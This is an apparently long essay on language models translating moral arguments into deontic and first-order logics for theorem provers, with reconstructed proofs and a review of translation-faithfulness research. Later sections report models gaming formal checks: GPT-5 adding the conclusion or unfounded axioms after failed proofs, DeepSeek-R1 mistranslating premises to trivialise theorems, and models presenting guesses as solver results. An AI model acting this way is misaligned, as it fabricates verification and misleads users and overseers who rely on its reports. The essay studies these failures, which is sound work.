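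Notation can affect accuracy even when the logic stays the same. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, gave seven models reasoning problems to translate into four formal languages. Two of the languages were notations for first-order logic, used with the same prover. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters averaged 33% accuracy with one notation and 16% with the other. DeepSeek-V3 did better with the second notation, at 84% against 77%, although that gap could be due to chance.

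Simple formulas can't fully explain KD's success, because KD would then have beaten FOL on common sense too, and it did worse. Using one letter for a whole clause may work poorly in the common-sense cases, which often depend on the meaning of individual words. Bioethics arguments may depend more on how whole sentences connect.

A run in plain propositional logic would help to separate these explanations. Each letter would still stand for a whole clause, as in KD, but there would be no obligation operator, so "you ought to treat" would be just another letter. If this run did as well as KD, then KD's lead over FOL would not be due to its theorems about obligation. This seems quite possible, because the prover can derive "O treat" from "benefit → O treat" and "benefit" by ordinary propositional logic, without using any theorem about O.

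The experiment also has no run without a prover, so it can't show how much the prover adds. Beiser and colleagues tested models both with and without one. GPT-4o-mini's best score was 84% when it reasoned step by step in English and 100% with a prover. DeepSeek-V3's best scores were 99.8% and 100%, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 99.2% without formal translation and 96% with it. Their problems were much simpler than moral arguments, but the benefit of a prover depended on the model. On BENR, a fair comparison would again need some hypotheses that don't follow, since a model could otherwise get full marks by always answering that they do.

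Farjami and colleagues don't report checking whether the successful formulas were faithful to the English. This affects all eight success rates, because a wrong translation can make a proof easier or harder. Quan and colleagues, by contrast, had people look for errors that a prover can't detect, such as wrong quantifiers. In the same test without syntax repairs, they found wrong quantifiers in 16% of GPT-4o's files for WorldTree. They also used a fixed set of rules to turn the formulas back into English and measured how similar the result was to the original sentence.

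### Would newer models do better?

Both models are far behind those of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The paper calls the other model "DeepSeek-V1" and cites a 2024 DeepSeek paper, although the earlier pipeline used the stronger DeepSeek-V3.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP by their newest systems in November 2026. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. The proof checker Lean verified versions of both proofs. A model that can write such proofs should have little trouble with the syntax of DDL_CJ, which may have caused half of DeepSeek's failures in that logic.

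The differences between the logics are harder to predict. They might disappear if a newer model could find a way to prove nearly every hypothesis in all four. The success rate would then be of very little use in judging which logic suits moral reasons, and researchers would have to compare the formulas directly.

No replication on newer models seems to have appeared. Farjami and colleagues promised to release their code and dataset "upon publication". The publications list of LoDEx, a research project hosted at Ruhr University Bochum, includes other work by Farjami and Redondi from 2026, but neither a published version of the BENR study nor a follow-up. The list is weak evidence that none exists, since it also omits the original preprint.

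## One case in four logics: the confused patient who refuses treatment

For the confused patient, Farjami and colleagues also describe how the model wrote down the reasons, which success rates don't show. The model found a valid proof in only one of the four logics, DDL_CJ.

The premise gives the facts of the case and the principles of autonomy and wellbeing, and the hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation connects them in four sentences:

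1. Because you should respect autonomy, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat.
2. Because promoting wellbeing is good, the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat.
3. The patient wasn't mentally competent when refusing, so the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision.
4. This undercuts the reason not to treat, so only the reason to treat is left.

Sentence 4 does not quite state the hypothesis. Most readers will assume that if the only reason left is a reason to treat, you ought to treat, but a prover needs a premise or a theorem that allows that step.

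### Four ways to write that a fact is a reason

Let t stand for "you give the treatment", b for "the treatment would save the patient's life", r for "the patient refuses" and n for "the refusal isn't autonomous". (Farjami and colleagues write A1 for the act and F2 for the fact that undercuts the refusal.)

| Logic | How the model wrote "the benefit is a reason to treat" | What links it to an obligation |
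|---|---|---|
| FOL | A predicate, such as ReasonFor(benefit, treatment) | Nothing, without a further premise |
| KD | A single letter | Nothing, without a further premise |
| DDLE | O(t/b) at first, then a single letter | Nothing, once it is a single letter |
| DDL_CJ | O(t/b) | Factual detachment |

First-order predicates apply to things, not to sentences, so the translator has to treat the benefit and the treatment as things. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), for example, treats John's leaving as a thing, and uses one predicate to classify it as a leaving and another to state that it really happens. A formula can then describe a leaving that never happens. A reason to treat needs the same distinction, because it can exist even if nobody gives the treatment. But even with a careful translation, FOL has no theorem that leads from ReasonFor to Obligatory.

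In KD, the model used the obligation operator for the command to respect autonomy and for the verdict, but not for the reasons. If p stands for the whole clause "the benefit is a reason to treat", then p and O t share no symbols, and KD's theorems about O don't apply to p.

DDLE began with the same formula as DDL_CJ but lost it during refinement, a change Farjami and colleagues attribute to the refinement procedure. This likely happened because the model retranslates the whole explanation in every cycle, and a new sentence about what counts as a "valid reason" is easier to write as a single letter than as a conditional obligation. The change may not have decided the outcome, since DDLE has no factual detachment and O(t/b) alone would not have led to a verdict.

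### The first repairs

When the first proof failed in each logic, GPT-4o described the gap and added a sentence to fill it. The table paraphrases both.

| Logic | The gap, according to GPT-4o | The new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| FOL | Nothing connects the patient's competence with the benefit being a reason to treat | The refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, unless the patient wasn't competent |
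| KD | The benefit is a reason to treat, but this doesn't lead to an obligation | If the benefit is the primary consideration and the refusal is undercut, you ought to treat |
| DDLE | The proof can't establish that the patient isn't competent | A refusal that isn't autonomous is not a valid reason not to treat |
| DDL_CJ | The lack of autonomy doesn't lead to an obligation to treat | If a refusal isn't autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing by giving life-saving treatment takes precedence |

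Farjami and colleagues divide these repairs into two groups. In KD and DDL_CJ, GPT-4o worked on the step from reasons to a verdict, while in FOL and DDLE it worked on the earlier question of whether a fact counts as a reason. They attribute this difference to the logics. They may be right, but four sentences from one case are little evidence.

The repairs in FOL and DDLE describe the undercut most accurately. Both remove the refusal from consideration without turning the patient's confusion into a reason to treat. However, neither fills the gap that GPT-4o had just described. In DDLE, a sentence such as "someone severely confused by a fever isn't mentally competent" might have filled it. In FOL, GPT-4o described the gap incorrectly. Whether the benefit is a reason shouldn't depend on the patient's competence, because a confused person gains as much from staying alive as anyone else.

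KD's repair was closer to working. If p now means that the benefit is the primary consideration and u means that the refusal is undercut, the new sentence is (p ∧ u) → O t. Sentence 4 of the explanation supplies u, but nothing in the original explanation supplies p. The repair in DDL_CJ has only one condition, that the refusal isn't autonomous, and sentence 3 supplies it. KD may therefore have failed at this point because of a stray phrase about the "primary consideration" rather than because its theorems were too weak. Farjami and colleagues don't describe the model's two remaining attempts to correct this.

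### Reconstructing the proof in DDL_CJ

Farjami and colleagues don't print the Isabelle proof. They do report that the model wrote both reasons as conditional obligations, turned the undercut into the rule that "the reason for A1 takes precedence" when F2 holds, wrote this rule as O(A1/F2), and detached the verdict. A proof that fits this description would be:

| Line | Formula | Meaning | Where it comes from |
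|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(¬t/r) | The refusal is a reason not to treat | Sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(t/b) | The benefit is a reason to treat | Sentence 2 |
| 3 | n | The refusal isn't autonomous | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | O(t/n) | If the refusal isn't autonomous, treating is obligatory | Added by the model |
| 5 | □ₐn | It is settled that the refusal isn't autonomous | Theorem, from line 3 |
| 6 | ◇ₐt ∧ ◇ₐ¬t | You can give the treatment, and you can withhold it | Unstated premise |
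| 7 | Oₐt | You ought to give the treatment | Theorem, from lines 4, 5 and 6 |

*Theory CJDDLplus*, a file of machine-checked results about the Carmo–Jones logic, contains both theorems. Line 5 depends on how the file states facts. If it asserts n as true in every world, then n is true in every actual version of the current world, which is what □ₐn means. Line 7 uses the factual detachment axiom, whose side conditions require line 6. Nobody would dispute line 6, but it isn't in the English text.

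The derivation can also be shorter, because Farjami and colleagues describe detachment as ending in O(t/⊤), not Oₐt. If the file asserts n as true in every world, O(t/n) is equivalent to O(t/⊤), and the verdict follows from lines 3 and 4 alone.

### Deleting the original reasons

Neither route uses the reasons in lines 1 and 2, so the proof is still valid if we delete them. We can also delete the fever, because sentence 3, that the patient wasn't competent, isn't derived from anything. The remaining premises are that the refusal isn't autonomous and that if it isn't, you ought to treat.

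If the adapted procedure discards unused sentences, as Faithful-Refiner does, it could delete both reasons the model had expressed in DDL_CJ from the explanation the reader finally sees. Farjami and colleagues don't print the final version of the explanation.

It is puzzling that the proof needed a repair. Line 2 has the same form as line 4, so if b is a settled fact, detachment gives Oₐt from line 2 without the new rule. Yet Isabelle didn't find a proof at first, possibly because the file never stated b. The English premise mentions the benefit only in describing the treatment, so a translator who uses one letter for each clause could easily miss it. It is also possible that Sledgehammer overlooked an existing proof, or that the model wrote O(t/b) only in a later cycle.

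If b was missing, adding the factual sentence "This treatment would save the patient's life" would have been enough. The verdict would then have followed from the reason the explanation gives for it. GPT-4o instead added a new moral rule.

### The refusal leads to an obligation too

Detachment applies to line 1 in the same way. The case states that the patient refuses, so r should be as settled as n. Line 6 again supplies the side conditions, which are that you can withhold treatment and that you can avoid withholding it. Lines 1 and 6 and the fact r therefore prove Oₐ¬t, which means that you ought *not* to give the treatment. The shorter route has the same problem, since O(¬t/r) becomes O(¬t/⊤) if the refusal is true in every world.

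So the file proves both the verdict and its opposite, unless the model left the refusal out of the facts. Farjami and colleagues don't discuss this. Their contradiction test wouldn't have caught it, because Oₐt and Oₐ¬t are consistent in this version of the logic. *Theory CJDDLplus* includes a theorem that combines two actual obligations into one, but only if you can meet both, and nobody can both give and withhold the treatment.

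Two opposite obligations are also enough to cause a deontic explosion like the one Kjos-Hanssen proved. As in the example of Sam and the canal, the conflict makes unrelated acts obligatory. If you can choose whether to phone the patient's sister, it follows that you ought to phone her and that you ought not to.

Reading Oₐ as "there is a reason to" doesn't rescue the proof. On that reading, Oₐt and Oₐ¬t could both be true without harm in an ordinary conflict between reasons. But according to the explanation, the refusal is no longer a reason in this case, and the patient's sister is irrelevant however we read Oₐ.

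Testing more than one hypothesis with the prover would reveal the problem. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* did this for an example based on European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, must keep the data if it does so, and must erase the data if it doesn't. It has processed some data unlawfully. Benzmüller and Parent tested whether the company ought to erase the data, whether it ought not to, and whether somebody ought to kill the boss. The rules and facts were contradictory in standard deontic logic, so the provers proved all three hypotheses. In the Carmo–Jones logic, they proved only that the company ought to erase the data.

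For the patient, the corresponding hypotheses would be "you ought to treat", "you ought not to treat" and, say, "you ought to phone the sister". A proof of the first would mean much more if the prover had also failed to prove the other two and Nitpick had found counterexamples to both.

### What happened to the undercut

In English, GPT-4o changed the undercut into a priority. Saying that an obligation "takes precedence" normally implies that whatever it overrides still counts. That describes a competent patient whose doctor overrides their refusal, but the confused patient's refusal never counted.

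The formula changed the meaning again. O(t/n) represents neither the benefit nor the refusal's role as a reason, so it can't express a priority between them. It is a rule to treat whenever a refusal isn't autonomous. The proof would therefore still yield an obligation to give the treatment even if it were useless.

The English repair mentions *life-saving* treatment, and the model's letter for the act may have included this. The rule would then not apply to useless treatments, but no theorem could use the benefit as a reason, because it would appear only in the letter's meaning.

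Once the model had written the refusal as an unqualified conditional obligation, DDL_CJ has no consistent way to cancel it. The direct way to write the undercut is ¬O(¬t/r ∧ n), which means that withholding treatment isn't obligatory given a refusal that isn't autonomous. This contradicts line 1, because strengthening turns O(¬t/r) into O(¬t/r ∧ n) as long as it is possible for someone to refuse without autonomy and go untreated. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that undercutting is "not exactly what DDL_CJ is designed for".

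The model could instead have changed line 1 to O(¬t/r ∧ ¬n), so that only an autonomous refusal is a reason not to treat. This is close to the English repair that GPT-4o proposed in FOL. It also fits sentence 1 better than the unqualified version does, since that sentence says only what a refusal would *normally* be. We can then prove the verdict from the benefit:

1. O(¬t/r ∧ ¬n): an autonomous refusal is a reason not to treat.
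2. O(t/b): the benefit is a reason to treat.
3. The benefit is settled, and you can either give or withhold the treatment.
4. By detachment, Oₐt: you ought to treat.

Nothing detaches from the first line, because the refusal isn't autonomous. If we delete the second line, the proof fails, as it should. So DDL_CJ can represent this case fairly well if the translator builds the exception into the reason.

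Even so, the proof of the verdict doesn't use the undercut. The last three lines would prove Oₐt for a competent patient too. The patient's confusion matters only because it prevents a second proof, of the obligation *not* to treat. In Horty's theory, by contrast, excluding a rule can change the verdict itself. A procedure that stops at the first proof of the hypothesis can't detect an undercut that works by making something else unprovable.

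### How much did the theorem explain?

Farjami and colleagues are right that DDL_CJ does some work that the model would otherwise have to do. In FOL, someone would have to write a premise linking ReasonFor to Obligatory, and choose predicates that match the rest of the file. In DDL_CJ, factual detachment already covers every fact and every act. If we replace O(t/n) in the reconstructed proof with the bare symbol R(t, n), we can no longer reach line 7, so the proof depends on the logical rules for the obligation operator. Not having to write a linking premise for every case could save considerable effort and avoid some errors.

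The saving is small in this proof. A model working in KD could get the same verdict by writing the new rule as n → O t, which is also one conditional sentence.

As an example of a connection "outsourced to the theorems", Farjami and colleagues give the one between what you have most reason to do and what you should do. Detachment doesn't provide this connection, because it applies to each reason separately without comparing them. GPT-4o made the comparison when it wrote that the obligation to promote wellbeing takes precedence. By then the moral question had an answer, "treat if the refusal isn't autonomous", which the theorem applied to the patient.

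### When a theorem connects separate premises

Theorems would play a larger role in a case like that of Smith, whose country demands service and whose religion bans joining the military. If m stands for joining the military and s for alternative service, the premises in KD are O(m ∨ s) and O¬m. Agglomeration and closure then give O s, so Smith ought to perform alternative service.

The theorems combine the two premises to prove that Smith ought to perform alternative service. Neither premise contains that verdict, so the translator didn't have to write it down, and the proof fails if we delete either one. KD doesn't also prove the opposite verdict, because both premises are true if Smith performs alternative service and stays out of the military in every ideal world. DDL_CJ gives the same result because the two obligations don't conflict.

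Alan Gewirth's argument for human rights is a more ambitious case. Gewirth held that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally committed to claiming a right to freedom and wellbeing. *Theory GewirthArgument* formalizes this in an extension of DDL_CJ. It belongs to a collection of files that Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues (2020), in *LogiKEy workbench*, describe as written by hand. The main steps are:

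1. You need freedom and wellbeing for any purpose whatsoever, so they are necessarily good for you.
2. A bridging premise makes them obligatory on the condition that they are necessarily good. By detachment, there is a primary obligation that you have them.
3. If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible, and your freedom and wellbeing are possible only if nobody interferes with them. So nobody ought to interfere, which is how the file defines your right to them.

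At first sight, this is what the patient's case lacked. None of the premises mentions a right. The file explicitly includes the side conditions of detachment, namely that freedom and wellbeing are possible and that it is possible to lack them. Nitpick confirms that the premises are consistent.

But the deletion test also reveals a problem here. The formal proof states that you act for some purpose and that this purpose is good, but it doesn't use either statement to derive the right. It gets a good purpose instead from the bridging premise that if φ is possible, then φ is obligatory given that φ is necessarily good for you. In DDL_CJ, a conditional obligation can be true only if its condition is possible. Being necessarily good, in the sense the file uses, doesn't vary from world to world, so if it is possible for φ to be necessarily good, φ *is* necessarily good. The premise therefore implies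 that everything possible is good for you.

This consequence ruins the argument in *Theory GewirthArgument*, which doesn't mention it. By detachment, anything that is both possible and avoidable becomes obligatory. The file states that you can have or lack freedom and wellbeing, so its premises prove both that you ought to have them and that you ought to lack them. The premises are consistent only because DDL_CJ allows such conflicts. As with the patient, the quickest way to find the error would have been to use the prover to try to derive the opposite conclusion.

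## When a checked proof rests on a wrong translation or an added premise

Specialists wrote the faulty premise in *Theory GewirthArgument* by hand, and Isabelle accepted every step that followed from it. Language models also make such mistakes, and they can write formulas faster than people can read them.

### What the prover can't see

A prover works only with the formulas, and a formula doesn't determine what its symbols mean. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) translates "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" as Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B). If we rename the predicates P₁, P₂ and R, every proof still works, although nothing in the formula now suggests a cube. So if a translator uses Wrong(x) for "x is illegal" in one sentence and for "x is immoral" in the next, the prover treats the two as the same property.

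For the same reason, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the formulas are correct. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort the possible errors into mistranslations, fabrications, omissions and contradictions. The most important ones for moral arguments are:

| Error | English premises | What the formulas mean | What the prover can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | Some lies are wrong. Ben lied about a surprise party. | Every lie is wrong. Ben lied. | Ben's lie was wrong. |
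| Reversed implication | If you broke a promise, you owe an apology. Dana owes an apology for stepping on someone's foot. | If you owe an apology, you broke a promise. Dana owes an apology. | Dana broke a promise. |
| Contradictory premises | Theft is normally wrong. Carl stole bread to feed a starving child, which wasn't wrong. | Every theft is wrong. Carl's theft wasn't wrong. | Anything, including that Carl ought to burn down the bakery. |
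| Invented axiom | You ought to return what you promised to return. Ana found a wallet. | The same, and Ana promised to return the wallet. | Ana ought to return the wallet. |
| Conclusion as a premise | Ana found a wallet. | Ana found a wallet. Ana ought to return it. | Ana ought to return the wallet. |

The errors about Ana are easy to overlook because most people would agree with the conclusion. An omission can be just as hard to notice. If the translator drops the word "freely" from "you ought to keep a promise you made freely", the translated rule also makes promises made under threat binding.

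A translation can have the right quantifiers in the wrong order. "One of your options is at least as good as all the others" has the form ∃x∀y. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∀y∃x, "for every option, some option is at least as good", which is trivially true because every option is as good as itself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes the same swap in a theorem about the maximum of a function. It argues that this kind of error is the most likely in practice, because the statement remains provable.

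### When the translation improves the argument

A translation can also be unfaithful by repairing a bad argument. *FaithformBench* calls this silent correction. Suppose somebody argues that lies are usually wrong, so Ben's lie was wrong. The conclusion doesn't follow, but if the model translates "usually" as "always", the prover will accept the argument.

This still happens with recent models. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

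Bastounis and colleagues found a related mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem but doesn't check every step of the written argument. This gap matters more in ethics, where people often agree on the verdict but disagree about the reasons for it.

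Tools that repair code until it compiles may encourage models to correct errors in the original argument without saying so. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system for checking proofs that students write in ordinary language. Experts judged its Lean translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The most likely cause was a repair loop that fixed the student's error because the Lean statement wouldn't compile otherwise. The prompt had told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

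### What human readers found

Quan and colleagues had people examine a random sample of 100 Isabelle files for each model. They looked for errors in variables, which Isabelle can detect, and in implications and quantifiers, which it can't. Depending on the dataset, 9–33% of GPT-4o's files had variable errors, 3–9% had implication errors and 6–18% had quantifier errors. For DeepSeek-V3, the ranges were 27–44%, 3–23% and 10–31%.

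The model's check of its own quantifiers made little difference to the success rate, but without it there were more quantifier errors:

| Dataset | Model | Quantifier errors, with → without the check | Success rate, with → without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | GPT-4o | 6% → 10% | 89% → 87% |
| e-SNLI | DeepSeek-V3 | 10% → 16% | 95% → 96% |
| QASC | GPT-4o | 18% → 23% | 79% → 83% |
| QASC | DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 35% | 90% → 93% |
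| WorldTree | GPT-4o | 16% → 19% | 56% → 49% |
| WorldTree | DeepSeek-V3 | 31% → 38% | 73% → 70% |

(The paper attributes the error rates "with the check" to the older Explanation-Refiner. This is probably a labelling mistake, since that system had no quantifier check to remove.)

Quantifier errors increased in all six rows, even in the three where the success rate rose. The sample included files from failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how many of the successful proofs contained a wrong quantifier.

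### Do models exploit the gap?

A prover can't check whether a translation is faithful, so a model pushed to produce a proof could get one by mistranslating. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming, which they define as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof to succeed when it would have failed with a faithful one. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from a dataset called FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models had to translate the premises into Lean and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that they could do neither. There were four conditions, each run three times:

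- **Baseline.** The model translated and proved in one pass, and chose its own answer.
- **Directed.** The model had to prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem ran once with "true" as the target and once with "false".
- **Nudged.** This was the same as the directed condition, but with a hint that a literal translation might not be sufficient and no example of reporting failure.
- **Two-stage.** The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received them back, with the original English, and had to add a proof without changing them.

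In the three one-pass conditions, 87–99% of the files compiled, and the models rarely forced a proof. In the baseline condition, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. When they had to prove a specified answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases.

If a model can prove a statement both true and false, at least one translation should be wrong, unless the problem itself is faulty. Both proofs succeeded on 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition, but most of these problems were faulty. One stated both that James worked in the lab and that he didn't. Excluding the faulty problems left at most four in any condition.

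Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed 124 wrong answers from the one-pass conditions and classified 95 of them as coming from faithful translations. It classified the translation as unfaithful for 17 of the 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition and 12 of the 75 in the other two, so the hint may have encouraged some gaming.

Separating the stages made things worse. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, despite the instruction not to. Kim and colleagues set aside two from faulty problems and classified the rest:

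| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that wasn't in the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| A claim that made the axioms contradictory | 12 |
| Other, including two additions judged faithful | 4 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly after an attempt without them had failed. On problems where it added axioms in some runs but not others, it needed an average of 2.06 attempts when it added them and 1.31 when it didn't.

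DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, because its errors came in the first stage. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test was that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the given premise as if it were already about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

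A program can find GPT-5's additions by comparing the files from the two stages, but it can't find DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations this way because the files agree. Claude missed the Olympics case and one in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The finding that gaming is rare in one pass therefore covers only gaming that these methods could detect. The evidence about DeepSeek-R1 is also more limited than the evidence about GPT-5, because the paper gives no count of DeepSeek-R1's first-stage mistranslations.

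A simple additional test would be to use the prover to check whether any single premise implies the conclusion. This would flag the Olympics case and the 59 cases in which GPT-5 added the conclusion as a premise. It wouldn't flag an added rule, like the one in the confused patient's proof, that needs one more fact to imply the conclusion.

In Farjami and colleagues' experiment, adding a premise after a failed proof is part of the procedure. Comparing the files before and after refinement would show the additions, but someone would still have to judge them.

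### Translating back into English

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. Quan and colleagues used fixed rules for the translation and a similarity score for the comparison. Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI, 0.78 on QASC and 0.60 on WorldTree, compared with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42 for the older system. But the score can miss serious errors. For "The boy is inside of the building", a formula that left out the building's role was translated back as "Boy in side" and still scored 0.81, above Faithful-Refiner's average on every dataset.

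*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses two models instead. One translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original sentence or any comments in the file, and the other compares this translation with the original. Removing the comments would be especially important for the KD files, where the English sentence appears directly above each formula. But if KD's formulas use single letters, the translating model also needs a key to them, and the key could be wrong.

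### Detecting empty proofs

Faithful-Refiner checks for contradictory premises by trying to prove "False" from them. But the prover may miss a contradiction, and finding one doesn't necessarily mean the translation is wrong. The premises about James in the lab, for example, were already contradictory in English.

Moral dilemmas raise the same problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) prompts a model to write the two duties in a dilemma as contradictory statements where possible, because the conflict makes it a dilemma. A pipeline that automatically repairs every contradiction could remove the conflict the argument was about.

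Mei and Douglas also check the finished proof by replacing its conclusion with a meaningless new symbol and seeing whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the premises are probably contradictory.

They introduced this check because of a theorem about an infinite list of numbers. The source ordered the numbers by absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by their real parts, which contradicted its other assumptions. The proof compiled, and all the AI judges in their comparison accepted the translation, so only the new check flagged it.

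The check doesn't detect a premise that restates the conclusion, because a proof that uses such a premise fails once the conclusion changes. It may also miss deontic explosion in DDL_CJ, where conflicting obligations make unrelated acts obligatory without proving "False". For that logic, a better check would keep the obligation operator and replace only the act with an arbitrary one that you can either do or avoid. If the premises imply that you ought to do that act, something has gone wrong.

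Mei and Douglas combine these checks with an AI judge and a numerical test, which evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. On three labelled datasets, 2–9% of the statements that passed were wrong, compared with 4–16% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. But the combined method also rejected 15–45% of the correct statements, compared with 8–18% for GPT-5.5.

Ethics has no direct equivalent of the numerical test, but the nearest substitute might be to test a general principle on cases where people agree about the verdict. For example, "Every lie is wrong" would fail on a lie that protects a refugee from a murderer.

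### Judging without a reference translation

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studies systems that judge translations without a correct version to compare them with. In its procedure, the prover checks the form of each file and an AI judge checks the content: whether each symbol refers to something in the source, whether each formula matches its sentence, whether anything is missing, and whether the conclusion follows. If a check fails, the model rewrites the relevant part.

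On e-SNLI, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final files, but a separate AI judge rated only 63.3% as faithful. The judge isn't very reliable, since it agreed with human annotators on only 70% of e-SNLI cases, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many accepted proofs rest on unfaithful translations.

The checks can also do harm by rejecting correct translations. Xu, Quan and Freitas prove that refinement can make a correct translation incorrect only after such a rejection. These rejections were common on e-SNLI. In a hand-checked sample, at least one check rejected a correct first draft in 24% of the problems. Refinement corrected the translation in 16% of the problems and made a correct translation incorrect in 8%.

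In one e-SNLI case, the model tried to close a gap in the argument by adding the premise that somebody was human. The premise wasn't in the source, but the judge didn't flag it, probably because it was plausible. A plausible moral principle could go unflagged for the same reason.

### When the model misreports the solver's answer

Even if the formulas are right and the solver has decided the question, the user normally reads a summary written by the model. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a proof certificate covers the formula but not the sentence that reports the result.

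Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues measured a related gap in *Know Your Limits* (2026). They had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into formulas. They then asked each model to say, as if it had run a solver on the formulas, whether the clause implied a hypothesis, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers also ran the solver, Z3, on the formulas.

All five models sometimes gave a definite answer when Z3's result was "neither". This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% with Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding invalid inputs. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" because an informal guess looks like the result of a formal proof.

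These guesses can be hard to notice because they are often right. Claude Sonnet 4.6's own answers matched the human labels in 83% of cases, while Z3's answers on the model's formulas matched in 74.5%. The model could use background knowledge that the formulas left out.

Farjami and colleagues count a success only when Isabelle finds a proof, so misreporting of this kind doesn't affect their success rates. It could still mislead a reader who sees only the English explanation and is told that a theorem prover has verified it.

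### What this means for moral arguments

There is no agreed reference translation for "your promise is a reason to buy lunch". Even much simpler sentences can have several correct translations. For "Every student passed some exam", Brunello and colleagues give one formula with exams as objects, one with a single predicate for "passed some exam", and one that includes grades. Which one to use depends on the rest of the argument.

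Missing context also leads both people and models to misjudge mathematical translations, according to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026). In ethics, the context may include the principle in dispute. Someone who thinks promises made under threat still bind will accept O(lunch/promise) as it stands, while someone who disagrees will want an exception.

In Wang and colleagues' study, two trained annotators disagreed on 19% of the contract cases, mostly about whether a hypothesis followed from the text or needed a further assumption. A study of moral reasons should therefore use several annotators and report their disagreements, instead of scoring every translation against one answer.

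Without a reference translation, researchers could still try to prove the opposite verdict, look for a single premise that implies the conclusion, and translate the same argument several times. Kim and colleagues found that a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "some" in one run and "every" in another. Such a difference shows that at least one translation is wrong.

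For the BENR cases, researchers could also publish the premises each proof used and mark the ones the model had added. No combination of model and logic produced more than 80 successful proofs, so two people could read them all.

Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for contracts. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In Ana's case, the system could report that she ought to return the wallet *if* people ought to return lost property to its owner. Someone who rejects that principle would then know which premise they disagree with.

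## How models reason with obligation and permission without a prover

Even when a prover applies the rules of the logic, much of Farjami and colleagues' procedure depends on what the language model takes words like "ought" and "may" to imply. The model could follow the rules of a logic or go by what the words usually mean. These mostly agree, so the most informative tests are cases where they lead to different conclusions.

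Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) ran an early test of this kind on 29 models in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The questions used "must" and "might" to express what is certain or possible given what we know, as in "Fido must be in the garden". On inferences whose validity nobody disputes, the best model was right 89.5% of the time when it answered without reasoning first. When told that the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, almost all the models wrongly inferred that the keys might be both upstairs and downstairs.

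Suppose Fido is either inside or outside, and you don't know which. If he isn't inside, he must be outside. It's not the case that he must be outside, because he might be inside. Modus tollens, which derives "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B", would then prove that he is inside, but you don't know that. Many models accepted this inference. But some of them rejected it when the second premise was "he might not be outside", although they agreed that "might not" implies "not must". They seem to have recognised the pattern of a valid argument without working out how "must" affected it.

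The models followed ordinary English more closely on strengthening the antecedent. Most rejected the inference from "if the match is struck, it will light" to "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". DDL_CJ allows the corresponding step for obligations, which is why the confused patient's refusal stayed in force in that logic. A model that writes O(¬t/r) but treats it as an ordinary "if" may fail to account for that consequence.

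### From "must" to "may"

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) directly tested how models reason about obligation and permission. In the main task, the model answers whether a hypothesis follows from one premise, across 640 problems in 11 patterns. Another 480 problems apply eight of those patterns to certainty and possibility. The paper also includes two-premise problems, 480 about obligation and permission and 480 about certainty and possibility.

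Five models tried the problems with three types of prompt. These are their scores on the 640 problems about obligation and permission:

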